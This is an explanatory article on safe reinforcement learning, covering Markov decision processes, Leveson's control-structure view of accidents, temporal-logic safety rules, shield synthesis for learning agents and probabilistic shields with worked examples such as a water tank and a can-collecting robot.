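# How outside controls shape a learning agent's actions and its model of the environment

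## Background: learning agents, environment models and outside controls

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. It finds out that an action is bad by taking it. In a board game, the result may be a lost game, but the consequences can be much more serious when the agent controls a drone over a street or a valve in a chemical plant. Researchers have therefore built outside controls that limit an agent's actions, or correct the model of the environment it uses to plan, while it is still learning.

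### How the agent learns

At each step, a learning agent observes the *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. Learning means improving the policy to get as much reward as possible over the long run, so an action with a low immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later.

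The standard mathematical description of such a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the rewards, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that what happens next may depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects what happens next.

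*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, illustrates this with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot distinguishes only two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery) go home and recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it, at a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters. With illustrative numbers in their place, the entire MDP fits in a small table:

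| Battery | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high (80%) or low (20%) | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 |
| low | search | low (95%) | 2 |
| low | search | runs flat, rescue, then high (5%) | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

If the robot searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, it spends five periods in six on a high battery, and its reward averages 2 × 5/6, or 1.67 per period. If it always searches, it spends four periods in five on a low battery, but its average reward rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.80. The best policy is therefore to keep searching even when the battery is low. A robot that correctly learns this policy runs flat about once every 25 periods, because a penalty of 3 is too small at these odds to outweigh the extra reward from searching.

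An agent can learn a good policy in two ways. A *model-free* agent keeps a running score for each action in each state, or adjusts its policy directly, without learning to predict what the environment will do next. A *model-based* agent first estimates the probabilities in the table, then uses them to plan. These estimates are its *environment model*, a description of what follows from each action in each situation. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes learning how the environment evolves from learning which action brings reward.

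The main argument for a model is that it reduces the number of interactions an agent needs. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that model-free methods need a great many interactions because they use each sample only to update a policy or a score. An agent with a model can use the same experience to plan or to generate extra practice data. A model also stays useful when the goal changes. If the robot's owner raises the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 30, a model-based robot can recalculate immediately and start recharging. A model-free robot has to run out of battery a few more times before its scores reflect the new penalty.

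The model may be wrong, however, and planning makes the error worse. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, warns that inaccuracies in a learned model do particular harm inside an optimisation process. A planner chooses the action with the best predicted outcome, and some predictions are best only because the model overestimates the outcome. Suppose the robot's true chance of surviving a low-battery search is 80%, but it estimates 95%. It will plan to always search, expecting to earn 1.80 per period. It will instead earn 1.50, less than under the cautious policy, and run flat every tenth period.

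### Why exploration is the difficulty

The robot could correct that estimate only by searching on a low battery. If it always recharges, it collects no evidence about the risk. It must therefore balance *exploration*, trying actions to find out what they do, against *exploitation*, using the actions that have worked best so far. A hundred low-battery searches would be enough to estimate the chance fairly well, but the robot would need rescuing about five times if the true figure is 95% and about twenty times if it is 80%.

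For the can robot this is tolerable, because somebody always comes to the rescue. Most reinforcement learning theory also relies on the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that theorists limit how bad a reward can be, reset the environment after each episode, or suppose that the agent can get from any state to any other. Under any of these assumptions, an agent can try everything and make up the losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

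Without the assumption, an agent may have to guess. Liaw and Plaut cite the "Heaven or Hell problem" from earlier work by Plaut and others, in which one action has unlimited positive reward, the other has unlimited negative reward, and the agent has no way to tell them apart. In Liaw and Plaut's own model, the agent sees an input at each step and either commits to a ready-made policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can earn an arbitrarily negative reward. Committing is known to be good on familiar inputs, and its reward can change only at a limited rate L as inputs become less familiar.

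Even so, Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks to zero when a run lasts T steps and every input lies at distance T from the familiar case. An agent can then lose about L × T from one wrong commitment, while an agent that never commits can forgo a reward of 1 at every step. They also give an algorithm that works when the inputs come from a fixed distribution, and it learns only inside a trusted region around the familiar inputs. But it assumes that abstaining is always safe and that the ready-made policy works well on familiar inputs, neither of which the agent discovered for itself.

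Other methods rely on different outside help, such as a full statement of the safety constraint or a mentor to ask. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) state the general point that an agent needs outside knowledge to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state.

### Where outside control can act

A *control structure* is a mechanism outside the learning algorithm that limits or redirects what the agent does, what it learns or what it uses to plan. It can act on the agent's actions, its rewards or goals, or its environment model. A control on any of these will keep the can-collecting robot from searching when its battery is low.

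Designers can control the robot's actions by removing "search" from its options when the battery is low, or by adding a device that sends it home if it chooses to search then. A *shield*, which engineers compute from a written rule and a model of the environment, works this way. It protects the robot from the first step, before the robot has learned anything.

One way to control the rewards is to raise the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 30, which makes recharging the better choice at the odds in the table. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists this technique as reward shaping. A closely related technique tracks penalties separately from rewards and requires the agent to keep them low. Unless the robot already has a good model, it discovers the new rescue penalty only after its battery runs flat. Even then, the penalty does not guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes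 that an agent that makes the best decisions its knowledge allows may still choose an unsafe action.

Changing the environment model is a less obvious way to control the agent. The designers can fix the chance of surviving a low-battery search at 80% in the model the robot uses to plan, regardless of its own experience, and the robot will then calculate that recharging is the better choice. This makes the model deliberately wrong, turning it into what one school calls a *planning world*. More often the aim is to make the model more accurate, or to stop the agent from relying on it when events contradict it. All of these methods work only on an agent that plans, so a model-free robot would carry on searching.

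Whichever control the designers use, the robot gets 1.67 per period instead of the 1.80 it could have had.

### The control has a model too

The term "control structure" comes from safety engineering, where it covers managers and regulators as well as machines. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argued that engineers should treat safety as a control problem, not only as a matter of parts that break. Drawing on older work in cybernetics, she wrote that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. A thermostat's model may have only one or two variables, while the model for air traffic control is enormous.

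On this account, accidents most often happen when the model doesn't match the process. In one of the real cases Leveson gives, software raised an aircraft's landing gear while it was on the ground, because the software's model had no record of the landing. In another, for much the same reason, a computer overrode the pilots' attempts to brake. A model can be wrong from the start, drift because feedback is missing or false, or be briefly out of date because measurements take time to arrive.

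The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands is a good example. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) discusses it at length. Operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after maintenance. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The safety devices worked as designed. One of them closed to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, so the pressure kept rising.

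An outside control on a learning agent is itself a controller, so it too relies on a model that can be out of date. Adding a control to an agent whose environment model may be wrong therefore leaves two models that could be wrong.

### Writing the rule down

A control also needs a goal, and if a machine is to check it, the goal has to be exact. A *specification* is a requirement in a formal language. The usual language is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes sequences of events. It takes simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the battery is flat", joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. *LeanLTL* (2025), which presents a framework for such logics in the proof assistant Lean, gives compact definitions. The four that matter most, applied to the can robot, are:

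- G, "always": G(not flat) means that the battery never runs flat.
- X, "next": X(home) means that the robot is at its base one step from now.
- F, "eventually": F(home) means that the robot reaches its base at some point.
- U, "until": (not search) U (charged) means that the robot does not search until its battery has charged, and that the battery does charge sooner or later.

The operators combine. G(low → X home) requires that whenever the battery is low, the robot is at its base one step later.

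Most work on outside control covers only *safety properties*, which are requirements whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formal definition, in which every sequence of events that breaks the rule starts with a finite *bad prefix* that no continuation can repair. G(not flat) is a safety property because once the battery has run flat, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. F(home) is not, because however long the robot has been away, it might still get home at the next step, so no finite record can prove the requirement broken. The "until" example is not a safety property either, because it requires the battery to charge eventually but sets no deadline. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property, as in "home within thirty steps".

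Safety properties can be more complex than "never enter this state". Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Checking such a rule requires memory, which an *automaton* can provide. It has a finite set of states and moves between them as it reads each new observation. With one reading per second, the valve rule needs five states: closed, open for one reading, open for two, open for three or more, and broken. If a "closed" reading follows only one or two "open" readings, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. If it follows three or more, the automaton returns to "closed". The agent has kept the rule if the automaton has never entered "broken".

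The automaton also tracks history that the MDP's states leave out. If a state records only "valve open", it is not enough to determine whether closing the valve is allowed, because that depends on how long the valve has been open. Engineers therefore pair each state of the environment with each state of the automaton. In the combined model, a rule about history becomes a rule about which states to avoid, which standard algorithms can handle.

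An automaton by itself can report a violation only after it has happened. To prevent one, the control needs an environment model to predict what will happen.

### Five views and four questions

Researchers disagree about where the environment model should come from and how far to trust it. In shielding, they compute the control in advance from a written rule and a rough model. The control then blocks any action that could lead to a violation or, in a looser variant, any action whose risk exceeds a stated limit. Control engineers start from a machine's equations of motion and try to prove that the control will always keep the machine within safe bounds. Other researchers let the control learn its environment model as it runs, so the limits on the agent change with new evidence. Others build the control into the agent's own goals and the model it uses to plan. For highly capable AI, some propose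 a single gatekeeper that lets an output take effect only if a person or program can show that the output meets a specification.

These views differ on four questions. How does outside control affect the agent's learning, given that it prevents some of the mistakes the agent would have learned from? What happens when the environment model is wrong, as it was at Moerdijk? Does the written rule match what people want? And when someone proves that a control is correct, how much of that proof applies to the real world rather than only to the model?

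## Computing the control in advance from a written rule and a rough model

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains why a learning agent cannot be made safe by proving, before it is switched on, that it will never break the rule. Nobody knows in advance how a learner will behave, and its choices are often partly random. There is no finished policy to check, even if the learner would have behaved safely.

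Shielding researchers, including Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu, argue that nobody has to verify the learner. If a separate component, the shield, checks every action before it takes effect, it is enough to prove that the shield works. The shield can be far simpler than the learner because it only has to cover what matters for the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone, whose shield can ignore the temperature and even the destination because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The learner handles what the rule leaves out. For a self-driving car, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the rule would cover lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the learner worked out how to arrive quickly and drive smoothly.

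### From supervisors to shields

In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems that produce events spontaneously and asked how an outside "supervisor" could keep the sequence of events within a legal set. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, sets out the theory. A supervisor can disable some events, such as a machine starting its next job, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. It chooses which events to disable based on the events so far, and it never forces an event to happen.

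A supervisor can enforce a set of sequences only if no uncontrollable event leads out of it. Ramadge and Wonham call such a set *controllable*. If the legal set is not controllable, the designers have to use a smaller set that is. Merging two controllable sets always gives another controllable set, so the legal set contains a single largest one, though it may be empty. A supervisor that enforces this largest set is as permissive as any supervisor can be without allowing illegal sequences.

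Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and lets only one of the animals through, and the supervisor can shut every door except one. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to get back to where they started. The calculated supervisor needs only two states. While both animals are at home, either may go out. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only the rooms from which it can return.

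The word "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed chip designs too complex for *model checking*, in which a program checks exhaustively that a design meets its specification. Engineers could instead generate the whole design from a specification, but writing a complete specification can be as hard as building the chip. Bloem and colleagues proposed to leave the design unchanged and attach a small circuit that enforces a few critical rules.

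Bloem and colleagues' example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The rules are that the two roads never have green at the same time, that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both are briefly red before green passes from one to the other. The controller may contain car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but the shield ignores these. It copies the controller's output to the lights unless that output breaks a rule, in which case it substitutes one that doesn't. Their program generated this shield in a fraction of a second, using 5 memory cells and 41 logic gates for the circuit.

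This method assumes that violations are rare, which is reasonable for finished hardware with an occasional bug but not for an exploring agent, which tries out bad actions all the time. After a violation, the shield may depart from the design's output for at most k steps. If the design breaks a rule again within those k steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the design. A shield for a physical system may also need a model of what the environment can do next. A traffic light can turn red at once, but a car heading for a cliff, an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, has to start braking long before the edge.

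### Turning the rule into a game

Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm therefore takes two inputs, the rule and an *abstraction* of the environment. The rule becomes an automaton that reads an observation and an action at each step, like the one described earlier for the valve. The abstraction is also an automaton. It records only which observations may follow which actions, without rewards or probabilities.

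The abstraction only has to allow every sequence of events that the real environment can produce, and it may allow others. If engineers know only that a pipe delivers between 1 and 2 litres a second, the abstraction can allow any flow in that range. It can also have a finite number of states even when the real environment has infinitely many.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. **Form the product.** The algorithm pairs the states of the two automata, in the way described earlier, and treats the result as a game. One player moves for the environment and picks the next observation. The other moves for the agent and picks an action. Both automata then advance together.

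2. **Mark the unsafe states.** The agent's side loses as soon as the rule's automaton reaches its error state. There is one exception. If the environment's player makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the game passes into a "paradise state", where the agent's side has won for good. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so its guarantee lapses if the abstraction is false.

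3. **Search backwards.** The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment's player can force the game into the set, whatever the agent's side does. It repeats this until it finds no more states to add. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that the search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

4. **Read off the permitted actions.** The states left over form the *winning region* W, from which the agent's side can keep the rule forever. In state g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows. In words, it permits an action if and only if the game is still winnable afterwards.

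Steps 2 to 4 do not depend on the learning algorithm or the task, so the same shield works for any agent in that environment.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work this through for a 100-litre hot water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows, so there is something for the agent to learn. All the agent can do is open or close the inflow valve. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule in LTL has four parts:

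- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third part means that if the valve is open now and closed a second from now, it is still closed two and three seconds from now. The fourth is the same with "open" and "closed" exchanged.

The product game has 602 states. One is a merged error state and another is the paradise state. The other 600 combine a water level with a record of how long the valve has been in its present position. (Six such records, for one, two or at least three seconds open or closed, and a hundred levels would give this number.)

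The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The highest legal level, in whole litres, is 99. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, and in the worst case 2 litres a second flow in while nothing flows out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 litres. Opening at 93 is safe because the level reaches at most 99, but opening at 94 could bring it to 100.

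The lower limit of 4 follows in the same way. The lowest legal level is 1 litre. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 1 litre a second can drain. The agent may therefore close the valve only at 1 + 3 = 4 litres or more. If the level sinks to 1, opening the valve stops the fall, because at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out.

The backward search arrives at these limits without anyone doing the sums. Its first pass picks out states such as "open for two seconds, level 98", where one more compulsory second of inflow could cause an overflow. The second pass adds "open for one second, level 96", because that state can lead to the one just mentioned. A third pass finds nothing new. With the valve closed at level 94, for example, the agent can simply leave it closed. On this count only nine combinations of valve and level are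 lost before the agent has actually broken the rule, and blocking every action that could lead to them gives the complete shield:

| Valve, after three seconds or more in position | Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | open it |
| closed | 2 to 93 | either |
| closed | 94 to 99 | leave it closed |
| open | 1 to 3 | leave it open |
| open | 4 to 97 | either |
| open | 98 to 99 | close it |

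Over most of the range the agent is free to look for the level at which the heater uses least energy.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Engineers can put the shield in one of two places. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. With the valve closed and the level at 96, the list contains only one action. The learning algorithm must be able to use such a list, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several widely used algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that can.

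A *post-shield* lets the agent choose from all actions, then passes on a safe choice and replaces an unsafe one. This works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit several ranked actions so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. The shield then picks an action itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

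Both kinds of shield rely on the same winning region, so they give the same guarantee. But a post-shielded agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because it never experiences their consequences. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. Designers must also decide what reward to assign to an action the shield replaced, which affects how the agent learns but not whether it is safe.

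### Two proofs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, meaning that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. The proof is by induction. If the game is in the winning region, then by the definition of that region, whatever the environment does next, at least one action keeps the game there, so the list of permitted actions is never empty. The shield permits only such actions, so the game stays in the region at every later step. Inside the region, the rule's automaton can be in its error state only if the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. The automaton therefore never reaches its error state if the abstraction allows everything the real environment can do.

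The safety proof assumes that the abstraction is true, the observations are correct and the starting state is inside the winning region. It assumes nothing about the agent, which can be untrained, badly trained or even trying to crash, and it uses no probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with its own observations, but they need this only to show that learning still converges.

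The other proof shows that the shield interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action because the environment's player could afterwards force a violation of the rule. Since the rule is a safety property, the violation would come after a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the abstraction and everything the agent has observed so far, and in which everything the abstraction allows has a positive probability. Any finite sequence of events leading to a violation therefore has a positive probability there. A shield that let the action through would be unsafe in this environment, which might be the real one.

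The shield is the least restrictive one that keeps the agent safe in *all* environments that fit the abstraction, and the real environment may be much less dangerous than the worst of these. If no more than 1 litre a second came through the tank's valve, the level could rise by only 3 litres in three seconds, and opening the valve at 96 would be safe. The shield would still forbid opening it above 93, because the engineers specified a flow of between 1 and 2 litres a second. A rough abstraction is easy to get right, but it makes the shield block some safe actions. The shield also ignores how unlikely an accident is, so it treats one that would happen once in a billion years the same as one that would happen tomorrow.

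### What the tests showed

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on simulated tasks, using an ordinary desktop processor:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes; at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving round a block | no crashes into walls | 2 seconds |
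| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | not reported |
| Water tank | the four parts above | under 1 second |

In the grid worlds, only the unshielded agents accumulated negative rewards. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In *Seaquest*, the shielded agent broke neither rule and scored as well as the unshielded one.

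The proof predicts these results, so they mainly confirm that such a shield is quick to build and runs alongside a real learning algorithm. Getting a good abstraction and reliable observations is harder, but these experiments made it easy. In the grid worlds, the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment. The only input to the car's shield was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so even when it drives straight at a wall, it has twenty steps to turn, enough for 150 degrees.

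In *Seaquest*, the agent had to learn from images of the screen, while the shield took the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine's shield would depend on instruments for this information. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly points out that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera has classified an object correctly.

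That article adds its own demonstration, in which a drone delivers packages while a second drone flies in the same area. To get an absolute guarantee against collisions, Könighofer and colleagues modelled the second drone as if it were trying to hit the first. The shielded drone never had a collision in five training runs. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after having many.

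### Shielding as a software library

For years this work stayed mostly among the people who invented it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, concede that shielding has seen few applications in reinforcement learning research, although its theory is well developed. They attribute this to the tools. Their group's earlier program, Tempest, ran from the command line and produced a long table that users had to build into their own training code. Most people who train agents work in Python and have never written a formal model.

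Pranger and Könighofer's remedy is TempestPy, a Python library that works with Gymnasium, the interface many training programs use to connect an agent to its environment. The user supplies a safety rule, a risk threshold and a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. Before training begins, the library computes the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk does not exceed the threshold. A threshold of zero gives the absolute shields described so far, while a higher one allows some risk. The user can then wrap the environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield with a few lines of code.

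Users also have to write a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. For practice, they can avoid both jobs by using MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters, because the software generates the PRISM model for these worlds. In one of them, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and kept getting caught throughout training.

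That solves the software problem, at least for grid worlds. For other environments, somebody still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the main remaining obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues had already called the need for some model the main drawback of their method, and argued that it was unavoidable. If an action is safe in some states and unsafe in others, the shield needs some way to distinguish those states.

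### How large the model can be

The other limit is the number of states. Ramadge and Wonham pointed out in 1989 that the work of the backward search grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that this number can grow exponentially with the number of components. One drone on a grid of 100 × 100 cells has 10,000 possible positions. Two drones have 100 million possible combinations of positions, and three have a trillion.

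*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that state-of-the-art methods handle billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. TempestPy handles far fewer. It works on *explicit* models, which list every state separately, and Pranger and Könighofer write that this restricts it to small state spaces. For a billion states with four actions each, the risk values alone would take up 32 gigabytes at eight bytes per value. Pranger and Könighofer plan to move to *symbolic* methods, which describe whole sets of states by formulas.

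Researchers have found several ways to stretch the limit:

- **Leave things out.** Features that do not affect safety can go, as with the drone's destination. This is usually the largest saving, but it takes an expert to tell which features are really irrelevant.

- **Model the parts separately.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes shields for the game Pac-Man that tolerate some risk. The method learns how each ghost behaves on its own in a small arena, then transfers the result to any maze and spreads the computation over several processor threads.

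- **Split the rule.** Ramadge and Wonham computed a separate supervisor for each requirement and ran them side by side, so that an event could happen only if all of them allowed it. They warned that supervisors with contradictory aims can bring the whole system to a standstill.

- **Compress the result.** *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that stores a shield as a decision tree and converts it into a more compact tree that makes exactly the same decisions. It is meant for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches.

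- **Compute as you go.** Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, and does its calculations in the time between two of the agent's decisions. It has no guaranteed upper limit on how long they take. It therefore suits agents that can safely stop and wait, which a car on a motorway cannot.

There may also be no possible shield even when the model is small and correct. Suppose the water tank held 7 litres instead of 100, with the same valve and the same rule. The highest legal level would be 6. If the valve is closed, the level may sink to 1, and the agent then has to open the valve or risk running dry. But opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could bring the level to 1 + 6 = 7 and overflow the tank. Leaving the valve open all the time would eventually cause an overflow too. No state of this tank is in the winning region,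 so the algorithm can't offer a safe action, even though this combination of inflow and outflow would be rare. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives weakening the safety requirement as the practical solution.

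## Allowing a stated amount of risk

When chance plays a part, many tasks resemble the 7-litre tank, because some rare sequence of events would break the rule whatever the agent did. A gust can push a drone into a wall, and any sensor can fail. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, while one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

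Even where zero risk is achievable, requiring it can leave the agent very little freedom. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, using a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that optimized only for reward fell into the pit in 12.5% of runs. A zero-risk shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

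*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a milder case, in which a delivery drone flies among buildings and wind has a 5% chance of displacing it in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it fly between the buildings, a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone would. Agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than the zero-risk agent or the unshielded one.

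### The weaker requirement

Some designers therefore replace "the rule always holds" with "the rule holds with probability at least 1 − p". With p = 0.05, at most one run in twenty may break the rule on average. Engineers can still combine the environment with the rule's automaton, and the requirement becomes that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. But the model must now include the probability of each outcome as well as the possible outcomes. Most of the methods below take these probabilities as known.

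The requirement also needs a time span. If a drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing in each minute of flight, it has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 minutes, and it will crash eventually if it flies forever. Designers often count only the risk over the next h steps, where h might be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

### Testing each action separately

The early probabilistic shields of Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and others check one action at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* measures an action's risk as TempestPy does, on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if

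δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, and with δ = 0 every action passes. Because the test compares each action with the safest one available, at least one action always remains, even in a state where every action is dangerous. However, if the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky action, and the shield is as strict as a worst-case shield.

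In Pac-Man, this shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its games and the unshielded agent 4%. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but neither agent won a game. The ghosts could still surround the shielded player because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent it.

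Later shields, including those in TempestPy, often compare the risk with a fixed threshold instead.

### Why the small risks add up

Neither kind of test guarantees that the overall probability of disaster stays within the stated limit. Heck and colleagues illustrate why with an agent that passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable, so the safest policy has a total risk of 10%. Taking the risky action in one of the first two states raises the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and taking it in both raises the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

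Suppose the limit is 20%. In the first state, the shield calculates that the risky action followed by safe behaviour has a risk of 19%, so it allows the action. If the agent survives, the shield calculates 19% again in the second state and allows the second risky action. Each decision passes the test, but the policy's total risk exceeds the limit. A relative test with δ = 0.5 also allows both actions, because 0.5 × 19% is less than 10%.

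*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* acknowledges that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers the alternative of blocking a risky action if the agent has already taken one, but rejects it because such controls tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and because they restrict an agent for past risks even if those risks did no harm.

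The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the requirement covers all runs from the start, including those in which the gamble failed. An agent that has survived a gamble is in no more danger than one that never gambled, but a shield that stops counting each gamble once it succeeds can't keep the total risk within p.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) still uses the step-by-step test. Its shield relies on probabilities estimated while the agent learns, and it ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. If the agent reaches a state where no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the safest action and those almost as safe.

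### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A worst-case shield keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal exit in either one of the rooms and the safe exit in the other meets the limit exactly. An agent that would take the fatal exit in both rooms is certain to die.

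Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the fatal exit. If the shield blocks that choice, it may be interfering with an agent that would have been safe on the right. If the shield allows that choice, it must block the fatal exit in the right room, which interferes with an agent that would have been safe on the left. The shield can't distinguish these agents because they differ in what they would have done in the other room.

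Heck and colleagues describe several ways to settle for less:

- An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it would allow both fatal exits.
- A *pessimistic* shield assumes the opposite. It guarantees the limit but would block both fatal exits, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a zero-risk shield.
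- A *saturated* shield commits itself in advance, for example by allowing the fatal exit on the left and never on the right. It guarantees the limit, and nobody could make it allow any further policy without losing that guarantee.

Heck and colleagues know of no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but their *online* shield approaches one gradually. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds each of the agent's blocked choices to the permitted set if even the most dangerous policy within the enlarged set would meet the limit. It must update between episodes because updating during one would allow the fatal exit in whichever room the agent entered, making the total risk 100%.

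The table shows some of the results for agents trained without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The step-by-step shield here limits how far an action's risk may exceed the risk of the safest action.

| Task | Limit | Zero-risk shield | Step-by-step shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
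| Corridor | 10% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Corridor | 20% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% |
| Power management | 1% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 1.0%; 79% |
| Drone, small grid | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; about 100% | 16.0%; 54% |
| Drone, large grid | 20% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% |

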